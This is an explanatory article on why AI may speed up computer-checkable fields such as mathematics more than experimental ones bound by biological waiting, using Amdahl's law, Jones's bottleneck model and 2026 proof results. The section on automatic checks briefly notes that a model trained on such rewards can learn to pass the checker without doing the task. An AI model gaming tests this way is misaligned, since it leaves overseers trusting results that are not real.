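# How AI may speed up simulated and experimental sciences at different rates

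## What makes research faster in one field than in another?

Scientific fields differ in how long they take to answer a question. A programmer can change a line of code and test it within minutes. A biologist who switches off a gene in a mouse waits weeks for the first pups, and a researcher who wants to know whether a habit in middle age delays dementia may wait decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now read papers, write code, calculate and propose explanations far faster than people can, but it cannot shorten the mouse's pregnancy. Fields where thinking and computing take up most of the time may therefore gain more from AI than fields where researchers spend much of it waiting.

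Research speed is how quickly a field reaches established answers, not how many papers or hypotheses it produces. In an in-silico field, such as mathematics or software, researchers can produce and check most results by computation. In an experimental field, they must check results by acting on or measuring physical things, including living ones.

### The research cycle

In most projects, researchers choose a question, form a hypothesis (a proposed answer), design a test, run it, analyse the results and verify the conclusion. Verification means establishing whether a proposed answer is true, by proof, computation or experiment. Researchers often return to earlier steps, since a failed test often exposes a fault in the design and a surprising result may call for a new hypothesis.

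Published versions of the cycle differ in detail. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) sketches eight steps. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) lists nine for biomedicine, including ethics approval and publication, and classifies only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical work. The other eight consist of handling information, which helps explain why people expect a good deal from AI even in biology.

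### A proof and a mouse

In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI set its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to work on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, according to Quanta Magazine. The agents took about 88 hours to prove that such a flow can break down, according to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and running the check took another 17 hours.

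Here the question was already posed, and hypothesis, test and analysis merged into a single search with no physical steps. A computer also verified the proof. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing proofs in a form that a machine can check was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Mathematicians otherwise rely on colleagues to read a proof, which can take months if the proof is long.

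In *Rapid Knockout and Reporter Mouse Line Generation and Breeding Colony Establishment*, Coleman, Brennan and colleagues (2015) wanted to see what each of two genes does by switching it off in mice. They ordered mouse stem cells that already carried the altered gene. An outside facility injected the cells into embryos and bred the resulting animals until some of them passed the alteration on to their pups. It took 28 months on average from order to delivery. The team then bred the delivered mice further, and each generation took eleven weeks: three of pregnancy and eight until the young could breed. Within six months they had mice with one of the two copies of the gene switched off. They needed more crosses to produce mice lacking both copies, which they needed to test what the body does without the gene.

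Two generations of pregnancy and growth take 22 weeks, or about five of the 28 months. Much of the rest went on waiting for cells and on failed attempts. The cells take at least four months to arrive, only three of the eight cell lines ordered were usable, and for one of the genes only 5 of 354 pups carried the alteration. Failures also cause longer delays in a slow field, because every repeated injection means another wait for pups. The project predates the routine use of CRISPR, a quicker way of editing genes. A laboratory today could avoid much of the first stage, but each generation would still take eleven weeks.

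Those eleven weeks are waiting time, the part of a project that people can't shorten by working faster because a natural process sets its length. The proof involved essentially no waiting time.

### Faster experiments and more experiments

People often confuse cycle time with throughput when they make claims about AI in the laboratory. Cycle time is the time from choosing an experiment to having its result. Throughput is the number of experiments that a laboratory completes in a given period, however long each one takes.

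Automation can greatly increase the number of experiments completed in a given time without making each one much faster. In a chemistry example from the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues, an automated system that handled 16 samples in parallel completed 688 experiments in 8 days. Each experiment would have taken about half a day by hand, so the reported gain is roughly fortyfold. But if the system ran around the clock and processed its 43 groups of 16 one after another, each group took about four and a half hours, which is close to half a working day. A chemist who needed the result of a single experiment would then have got it hardly any sooner.

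Throughput helps most when the questions are independent of one another. A laboratory with enough cages can study a hundred genes in the time it needs for one. In much of research, though, each experiment depends on the result of the one before, so progress is limited by cycle time. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, Malina, who works on machine learning at a biotechnology company, describes a cell culture that fails to grow. The cause might be a badly prepared medium or an ingredient added at the wrong moment, and finding it can take several rounds of experiments, each lasting days and ruling out one possibility. A software engineer with a comparable problem can start testing possible causes within minutes. Malina thinks that this difference in feedback, together with the programmer's greater control over the variables, explains much of the gap in pace between the computational and biological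 sciences.

Neither number guarantees research speed, because a field can propose answers much faster than it settles them. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that laboratories had independently made 736 of the 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by an AI system, GNoME, at the time of publication, or about one in three thousand. The other predictions aren't necessarily wrong, and nobody needs to make all of them, but for now they remain candidates.

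### Three causes of delay

Natural processes are the first cause, because embryos grow, crops ripen and diseases progress at their own pace. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time". Their examples include drought-resistant crops, which need one or more growing seasons in the field, and treatments for chronic disease, which need years of monitoring in patients. In at least some cases, the pace depends on chemistry inside cells. Early development takes half as long in mice as in humans, and researchers traced the difference to the speed of basic chemical reactions in each cell, according to BPoD (2020), a biomedical picture site.

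The second cause is a shortage of equipment, materials or skilled people. Particle accelerators have a limited number of beam hours and telescopes a limited number of nights. The defective cell lines in the mouse project are an example of a materials shortage. A shortage of computing power can slow even mathematics. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort, which used roughly 10,000 agents, in the "millions of dollars".

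The third factor is institutions: ethics boards, funders, regulators and journals. The organisers of one study of traumatic brain injury sent the same protocol to every ethics board, so differences in the science can't explain why some boards took longer than others. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* gives a median of 114 days from submission to approval, with a range from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at a centre in the United Kingdom. For animal research, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* gives the British government 40 working days to decide on a complete application for a project licence, and up to 15 more if the application is complex. The whole process can take up to a year according to the University of Edinburgh, where a local ethics body examines the application before the government does. Journals also add delay. Hebenstreit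 and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round.

Only the first cause is fixed by nature. Funders can buy more instruments, and governments and journals can change their procedures, though ethics review and long safety monitoring protect people. Even some natural delays can be shortened by choosing a different organism. *E. coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes, while *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, and McCarty suggests in *Levers for Biological Progress* that laboratories could switch to such faster growers. The switch may be easy when the bacteria are used only to copy DNA. It is harder when the organism is itself the subject, because a result in a fast species still has to hold in the slow one.

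Real projects mix all three causes, and people's accounts of them can mislead. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects that they had led to publication. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and cognitive tasks took up 73 per cent of that time. That share may overstate how much of the work AI could compress, because the category includes ethics approval and the publication process. The researchers named publication as one of the three most time-consuming tasks, so some of the "cognitive" time must have been spent waiting. The sample is also small. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divides research differently, separating insight and routine labour, which AI addresses most directly, from experiments, infrastructure, and verification and regulation. A bottleneck here is the step that limits the pace of the whole when the other steps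 get faster.

### The range of fields

Fields range from in-silico to experimental, with many in between. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, orders disciplines by features such as the cost and speed of feedback, whether researchers can undo an intervention, and how much responsibility comes with the final claim. It places the computational and formal sciences at one end, physics, chemistry and parts of biology in the middle, and medicine, the social sciences and the Earth sciences towards the other end. Ranking fields by cycle time alone gives a similar order, though the figures below are rough and every field includes faster and slower work.

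| Field | One cycle | Typical cycle time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking a proof by computer | Milliseconds to hours | Duraisamy; Willison |
| Software | Changing a program and testing it | Minutes | Malina |
| Machine learning | Training a model and measuring its performance | About 15 minutes for a small automated study; over a week for a leading model | Hebenstreit and colleagues; OpenAI's dates, below |
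| Weather forecasting | Comparing a forecast with the weather | Hours on past records; days on new weather | Length of the forecast |
| Chemistry | Running a reaction and measuring the product | Hours | Hebenstreit and colleagues |
| Cell biology | Altering cells and growing them | Days to weeks | McCarty |
| Developmental biology | Breeding one generation of mice | About 11 weeks | Coleman and colleagues |
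| Human ageing | Following people into old age | Decades | McCarty |

Machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, runs its experiments on computers, but hardware still limits its speed because large experiments occupy many expensive chips for a long time. Going by the dates in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had been in training since 28 August and was still in training when OpenAI published its account on 8 September. Labs can reduce this kind of delay by paying for more chips.

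Weather forecasting also relies on computation, but its results have to be checked against real weather. Although a five-day forecast cannot be checked until five days later, developers can test a new model in hours by running it on past weather and comparing the output with what happened. AI models have become very good at short-term forecasts, and Duraisamy stresses that they build on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on methods for feeding in sensor data. Fields without a similar archive of past observations cannot test models this way until they have collected one, however good the AI is.

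In some of the slower fields, the pace of research depends on how fast living things grow and age. According to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, the fastest-dividing human cells need about eight hours to copy their DNA and roughly fifteen more for the other phases of the cell cycle, and cells fresh from living tissue can take weeks to spread across a flask. Research on ageing is the extreme case of slow-feedback research, in which months, years or decades pass between starting a test and learning its result. It relies heavily on longitudinal studies, which measure the same people, animals or places repeatedly over a long period. To shorten the wait, some researchers study mice, which live 1.3 to 3 years according to the Jackson Laboratory, a supplier of research mice. Others use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome, such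 as a blood marker in place of survival.

A single field can include both fast and slow work. In genomics, the study of an organism's whole DNA, Hebenstreit and colleagues report that an AI agent took 5 minutes to find which genes were more or less active in one set of samples than in another, a job for which two specialist facilities quote 10 to 12 hours. Crop genomics uses the same kind of fast computation to predict which plants carry useful genes. Breeders then have to grow the plants in several environments, as Tomašev and colleagues note, so growing seasons limit the pace. The Earth sciences also include both kinds of work. *AutoResearch AI* places them near the slow end because many of their claims need long validation on systems that nobody can manipulate, whereas *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) singles out their simulation-heavy parts when it explains why AI's impact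 varies so strongly between fields.

### Comparing speed-ups

The speed-up factor of a task or project is its old duration divided by its new one, so a project that used to take ten months and now takes five has a factor of two. The question for the sciences is how the speed-up factors of different fields compare when they all use the same AI. Holding the AI constant matters because a field may also speed up more than others simply by spending more on AI or adopting it sooner. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses a related phrase, "marginal returns to intelligence", for how much a task gains from more intelligence.

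How much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research time spent on steps that AI can shorten. The field's present pace is a poor guide to that share. A computer can check some proofs in milliseconds, yet the Navier–Stokes problem went unsolved for 26 years with a prize attached, because mathematicians lacked the argument. AI could remove much of a long delay that consists of thinking, but almost none of a growing season that lasts a few months.

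## How much can AI speed up research when part of it cannot be hurried?

Suppose a project takes nine months of work that AI can shorten and one month of waiting for animals to grow. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 months instead of ten, which is a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Making the work a hundred times as fast raises the speed-up to about 9.2 times. No AI can raise it past ten times, because the wait alone still takes a month.

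Computer scientists call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. They use it to estimate how much faster a program will run when only part of it benefits from extra processors. It holds for any job whose steps follow one another:

speed-up factor of the whole = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI can shorten, and S is the speed-up factor for that share. The rest, 1 − f, takes as long as before. As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). This limit is 2 if AI can shorten half of the time, 10 if 90 per cent, and 100 if 99 per cent.

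Once AI is fairly fast, therefore, making it even faster adds little to the overall speedup. In the ten-month project, raising S from 100 to 1,000 increases the overall speedup from 9.2 to 9.9. Using an animal that grows in half the time, with S still at 100, would increase it to almost 17.

### A three-year biomedical project

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biomedicine, counting in months instead of shares:

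total research time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up factor) + non-compressible time

Non-compressible time is time spent waiting for biological processes, such as the growth of cells or a tumour. The team splits the compressible time into cognitive and physical work and gives each its own speed-up factor.

To choose the factors, the team searched five years of publications, up to March 2025, for measured gains. It found 20 gains in 16 publications, most of them either small or very large. Among the small gains, consultants worked 1.3 times as fast with AI, and a robotic system made a set of 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. Among the very large ones, an AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Another carried out whole computational studies, from reading the literature to running the analyses, in about 8 hours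 instead of 7 to 14 weeks.

The team chose a factor of 2 from the cluster of small gains to represent the AI of 2025, for both cognitive and physical work. It chose factors of 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work from the large gains to represent a future AI, including robots, that does expert-level research with little or no supervision.

The worked example is an imaginary project of 36 months, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of compressible laboratory work and 3 months of biological waiting. With the higher speed-up factors, the cognitive work shrinks to 0.24 months and the laboratory work to 0.36, while the waiting stays at 3. The whole project then takes 3.6 months, a speed-up factor of ten, and waiting grows from 8 to 83 per cent of the total. Even infinitely fast AI and robots could only raise the factor to 12, because the 3 months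 of waiting would remain.

| Project length in months | Laboratory work at today's pace | Laboratory work 2 times as fast | Laboratory work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at today's pace | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The bottom left figure is for a laboratory with superb AI and no robots. Its project takes about a year, a threefold speedup. Robots without better AI speed up the project less, because they don't shorten the 24 months of cognitive work.

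The speed-up factors are the weakest part of the example, because they mostly describe single tasks in favourable conditions, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts to save time. One commercial cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote users, reports speed-ups for both a single task and a whole project. It says it produces publishable data 90 times as fast as usual, in a day instead of three months, but only halves the time to publication, from 1.96 years to one.

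Another problem with the factor of 25 is that many of the physical gains come from handling samples in parallel and around the clock, as Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge. Those gains don't carry over if the nine months of laboratory work are a chain of dependent experiments. In one protein-engineering project, AI and automated testing cut a job of 6 to 12 months to six months, a speedup of at most 2 times. The job still took that long partly because the team had to wait for deliveries. Team members thought it could take one or two weeks if everything ran continuously, which would be a speedup of 15 to 50 times.

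The team also applies the factor of 100 to ethics approval and publication, because it classes both as cognitive work. In the literature it cites, ethics approvals take 50 to 138 days on average, and journals take 91 to 639 days from submission to publication. If AI can't shorten these delays, a project that faces only the shortest of each, 141 days in total, would take about 8.2 months instead of 3.6, and the speed-up factor would fall from ten to 4.4.

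The eight senior researchers the team consulted also had doubts when asked whether factors of 100 and 25 were plausible for a project they had led. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought the factor too high, as did seven of eight each for running experiments and generating hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the factor plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for preparing a manuscript and three of eight for publication, with the others divided between too high and too low. One pointed out that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals simply take[s] a definite time". All eight expected the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

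Eight researchers are too few to settle the matter, and they were judging an AI that nobody had seen. Their doubts about whether AI can form hypotheses depend on how good AI becomes, but blood samples will take as long to collect in 2030 as they did in 2025. Even if the researchers are largely right, the gain would still be substantial. If AI only doubled the speed of half the cognitive work in the example and sped up everything else by the higher factors, the project would take about 9.5 months, a speedup of 3.8 times.

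### Two projects of equal length

The example contains little waiting. Two invented projects, each lasting 36 months, illustrate how much AI's speedup could differ between fields. One consists entirely of cognitive work, while the other has 30 months of waiting and 6 months of cognitive work.

If AI makes cognitive work 100 times as fast, the first project takes 0.36 months, or about 11 days, a speed-up factor of 100. The second takes 30.06 months, a factor of about 1.2. The two teams used to finish at the same time, but now the first could complete 83 projects, one after another, before the second completed one.

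This gap depends heavily on how good the AI is. The table gives the speed-up factor for the two invented projects and, between them, for a project with the same 3 months of waiting as the biomedical example. In each calculation, AI speeds up all the work it can shorten by the same factor.

| Speed-up factor of the work | No waiting | 3 months of waiting | 30 months of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.09 |
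| 10 | 10 | 5.7 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.8 | 1.20 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 12 | 1.20 |

When AI only doubles the pace of work, the speed-up factor of the project without waiting is less than twice that of the project with 30 months of waiting. A small gap between fields in the early years of AI is therefore not evidence against a large gap later. The slow project also gets much of its benefit early. AI with a factor of 2 saves three of the six months that any AI could save without shortening the wait, and AI with a factor of 10 saves 5.4 of them. Later improvements in AI shorten the project very little unless they remove some of the waiting.

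### When a laboratory can move its money

Amdahl's law assumes that the people and equipment at each step stay fixed, but a laboratory that saves money on one step can spend it on another. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that divides a fixed budget among many tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. The team uses a machine only where it produces more per dollar than a person.

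How much AI helps depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and a number θ (theta) that measures how strong the bottlenecks are. Progress is an average of the output of the separate tasks, and θ determines which kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so high output at one task makes up for low output at another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of one over each task's output, and low values dominate it. As θ falls towards minus infinity, progress comes to depend only on the task with the lowest output.

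*AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives a simple case in which half of the tasks in a cancer project become infinitely productive and the other half stay at a productivity of one. The ordinary average would be infinite, but the harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/∞) = 2. Amdahl's law also combines the speeds of different steps by a harmonic mean, so it corresponds to θ = −1 in the model.

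At θ = −1, if machines become infinitely productive at everything they do, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

1 / [ρ(1 − s)]²

where s is the share of research spending that goes on machines at the start, and ρ (rho) is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. Jones sets s at one-third, because wages account for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics.

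If machines become infinitely productive but take over no new tasks, ρ is 1, the bracket is two-thirds, and progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. If AI also takes over 25 per cent of human research tasks, ρ is 0.75, the bracket is one-half, and progress becomes 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90 per cent instead, ρ is 0.1, the bracket is one-fifteenth, and progress becomes 225 times as fast.

The gain is squared because the team can move its money to the tasks that remain. When a third of the effort becomes free, Amdahl's law gives a factor of 1.5. Spending the whole budget on the remaining tasks also lets the team do 1.5 times as much of each, so the total gain is 1.5 times 1.5, or 2.25. The factor of 225 is likewise 15 times 15. Even so, making a third of the work free little more than doubles progress, a result close to the "weak links" argument that another economist, Charles Jones,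 makes about the whole economy.

The figure of 2.25 is an overestimate in one respect, because much of the non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI can do only half of today's machine tasks, it would raise progress by just 44 per cent even if it were infinitely productive at those tasks.

For AI that is better than today's machines but not infinitely good, Jones has a longer formula:

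{ λ^(−b) × s × [1 − ρ(1 − γ)] / γ + ρ(1 − s) }^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

The new symbols are γ (gamma), the share of tasks that machines do at the start, and λ (lambda), the factor by which their productivity rises. When λ is infinite, the first term vanishes and the short formula remains. Jones uses the longer formula to work out what AI would need to make progress ten times as fast, starting from machines that do half of all tasks. At θ = −1, no level of intelligence is enough until AI takes over about half of the tasks humans still do. Machines must become about 100 times as productive if AI takes on 60 per cent of those tasks, and about ten times as productive if it takes on 80 per cent.

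Automating more tasks isn't enough either if the machines are mediocre. If today's machines spread to every research task without improving, progress would again become 2.25 times as fast, given the same starting shares. If the machines were only just worth their cost, progress wouldn't speed up.

Jones concludes that the range of research tasks AI can do matters more than how brilliantly it does a few of them, and he expects the gain to vary by field. A superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the tasks are thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. He thinks the gain may be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the tasks.

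These multiples describe the first effect of better AI. The later pace depends on another parameter, φ (phi), which captures whether progress gets easier or harder as it accumulates. If φ is above zero, each advance makes the next one quicker, and if it is below zero, researchers use up the easier discoveries and the pace falls. For example, if φ is −1 and a field's initial pace rises a hundredfold, in the long run the field ends up only about ten times as far along as it would have been, because it reaches the hard problems sooner. A fast field could therefore lose part of its lead.

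For outcomes that people measure by their growth rate, such as income per person or the power of computer chips, the early boost fades whenever φ is below one. Jones cites evidence that φ is below one in both cases.

### Money, time and the list of tasks

Jones measures progress per dollar, not time to an answer. His factor of 225 holds only if a team that spends fifteen times as much on the remaining tasks gets fifteen times as much out of them. That may be roughly true of paid hours at a microscope. A laboratory that spends fifteen times as much on breeding mice gets fifteen times as many litters, but each generation still takes eleven weeks.

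The extra litters are still useful. A field that can follow fifteen groups of patients with the resources once needed for one learns more in ten years, and by Jones's measure it has sped up, but it still has to wait ten years for the first answer. For slow-feedback research, then, Jones's figures are a better guide to throughput than to how long a single project will take, for which the formula of Hebenstreit and colleagues is better.

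The formula also assumes that each task begins when the last one ends. Real teams do some tasks in parallel, and projects sometimes sit idle. Hebenstreit and colleagues leave out both effects and expect the two errors to partly offset each other. That may be reasonable for a laboratory project with three months of waiting, but it is much less safe when waiting takes up most of the project. In the invented project with 30 months of waiting, the team could do most of its six months of thinking while the animals grow. The project would then take not much more than 30 months even without AI, so faster thinking would save almost nothing. For such projects, even an estimated speedup of 1.2 times may be too high.

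A bigger objection is that both models start from a fixed list of tasks, which AI may change. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility of replacing an experiment with a simulation, or of choosing experiments so well that fewer are needed. Either would cut the waiting, which would help a slow field far more than any further speed-up in thinking. For example, if the 30 months of waiting consist of five six-month rounds, and better choices let the team stop after two, the waiting falls to 12 months and the speed-up factor rises from 1.2 to about 3.

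The list of tasks can also grow. Jones mentions a comment by the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers transformed some central tasks and people still do a large share of the rest. New tools can create work for people, such as checking what AI produces. Jones expects researchers to add verification tasks in fields where one mistake can ruin a project.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

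Much of Jones's argument depends on θ = −1. His main evidence is a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. But the study measured how results vary with the people who do the research, not with the machines. Applying its estimate to AI assumes that a brilliant AI and a slow experiment combine in the same way as two human colleagues.

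Jones's other evidence is historical. A computer can run a statistical analysis in seconds that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't become ten times as fast at understanding the economy. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, removed one hard step in drug design and left many others. These examples suggest that θ is below zero, because at zero or above an almost infinite gain at any task would have made progress explode. But they can't show whether θ is −1 or −1/2. If statistical calculation accounted for a tenth of the effort in economics, reducing that effort to zero would speed up progress by 23 per cent if θ is −1 and by 37 per cent if it is −1/2. Nobody could tell those apart from the history of economics, and Jones concedes in his 2026 talk that nobody knows quite how to measure the field's progress.

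The difference matters a great deal once AI does most of the work. The exponent in the short formula is 1 − 1/θ, which equals 2 at θ = −1, 1.5 at θ = −2 and 3 at θ = −1/2. If machine spending is again one-third and AI is infinitely productive, the rate of progress increases as follows.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | θ = −2 (stronger bottlenecks) | θ = −1 | θ = −1/2 (weaker bottlenecks) |
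|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25 per cent | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50 per cent | 5.2 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90 per cent | 58 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

The model gives a single-digit speedup when AI takes over few tasks, whichever value of θ is right, but when AI takes over nearly all of them, the speedup ranges from dozens to thousands of times, depending on θ. The estimates are therefore much less certain for fields that AI can take over, and those fields account for most of the uncertainty about the gap between slow and fast fields.

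Researchers can at least measure the share of tasks that AI can do. Jones points to PaperBench, a test that breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system managed 21 per cent of them in early 2025, but that score is a poor guide to the AI of late 2026. Such scores can also overstate how useful AI is. In an exam, 98 per cent is excellent because the mark is an ordinary average of the candidate's answers, but Jones remarks in his talk that the missing 2 per cent can destroy a rocket.

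Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, make a more optimistic assumption about how tasks combine. They divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing them. They multiply the productivity of the four stages together, so doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles overall productivity. This resembles θ = 0, where better thinking can make up for slow experiments.

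In their example, a team is looking for the one molecule, among a vast number of candidates, that will bind to a faulty protein. If each molecule it tests has a 1 in 100 chance of being the right one, the team needs about 100 tests on average. An AI that raises the chance to 1 in 10 cuts that to about ten, so the search takes about a tenth as long even though each test takes the same time. AI could therefore bring large gains in fields where few tests succeed, without changes to the laboratory work.

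But better designs can't raise a test's chance of success above one. Once every test succeeds, the pace depends on how many tests a scientist can perform in a given time. A search that relies on a two-day binding assay can still be fast, but one that relies on a ten-year study of patients takes at least ten years, even when the first guess is right.

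## How fast are fields moving where a computer can check the result?

When a computer program can test a result, there is almost none of the waiting that limits a mouse experiment or a patient study. An AI can write a proof or a piece of code, run it through a checker, read the error message and try again thousands of times a day, without ordering materials or booking an instrument. Mathematics, where proofs can be checked this way, sped up dramatically in the second half of 2026. AI research is also done on computers, but the evidence that it has sped up is much weaker.

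### Why cheap checking helps

Suppose an AI gets a hard problem right once in 1,000 attempts. A program that checks each attempt in ten seconds would check all 1,000 in less than three hours. A human referee who needs a day for each would take almost three years. If each attempt had to be tested on a new generation of mice, and each test took eleven weeks, testing them all one after another would take more than two centuries.

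The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open mathematical problems, and volunteers set their own AI agents to work on them. A proof checker tests each submitted proof, so nobody has to spend time on wrong attempts. The research group Epoch AI also chose problems with automatically checkable solutions for its collection of unsolved problems. Its *FrontierMath* explains that judging ordinary mathematical papers is laborious and that even people make mistakes at it.

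Automatic checks also help developers train the AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Training makes the kind of reasoning behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. If four attempts out of 100 pass the checker, training shifts the model towards whatever those four had in common, and the next 100 may include ten that pass. Developers can repeat this over a huge number of problems because nobody has to mark the answers. They can't do the same with experiments on mice. When people or other models mark the answers, scoring costs more and the model being trained can more easily get high scores for bad answers.

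This is a good reason to expect AI to improve fastest at work that a computer can check, and its record in mathematics fits that expectation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that AI systems struggled with simple school word problems five years ago. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Little more than a year later, AI was solving famous open problems. But the companies also used far more computing power over those years, so we can't tell from this record how much of the improvement came from automatic rewards. A model trained with such rewards can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere.

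### What a Lean proof establishes

To prove a theorem in Lean, someone writes its statement in Lean's language, with exact definitions, and then writes the proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If the kernel accepts the code, readers can rely on the proof without following it. They still have to read the statement, because the code could correctly prove something other than the intended theorem.

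CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions for a machine. People wrote a well-known proof by hand that it is correct, which took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

AI has greatly sped up the work of translating proofs into a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians expected this to take several years for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's researchers did it in 11 days with an internal model, SiliconANGLE reports. Several dozen agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. An earlier attempt had failed, and Anthropic credits the later success to a tool that helps agents choose their next step.

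In another project, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from an older proof language into Lean. Theorem's *lf-lean* puts the human effort at about two person-days, roughly 300 times less than the estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Theorem, a software verification company, made that estimate itself. Both projects started from known mathematics, so they are evidence about how much effort verification takes, not about discovery.

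### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, to measure how fast AI is answering questions that mathematicians care about. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months up to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The rate rose about seventyfold, from less than one a year to the equivalent of 64 a year.

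This count measures research speed better than a count of papers would, because it covers answers to questions that people had already asked. Ranking problems by mentions also excludes obscure ones that nobody had seriously tried to solve. But a problem can be much discussed without being important, and AI companies have an incentive to go after famous ones. The count also covers the first months of a surge in solutions, when AI was working through a backlog that had built up over decades. Each of those problems can be solved only once, so the seventyfold increase is a poor guide to the pace in 2027.

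djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly collected easy wins by finding counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports, from the same analysis, that 95 of the 300 were solved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. The blog estimates that the last six months brought 25 years' worth of research, which implies a speed-up of about 50 times instead of 70. The two figures agree fairly well, given how rough both are.

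Many of the year's results came from OpenAI, which released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. It claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made some progress on roughly one in eleven.

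The results were also cheap to produce. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000, but stress that this estimate is rough. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total is $1,100 to $11,000 per result. A month earlier, OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem alone.

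The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

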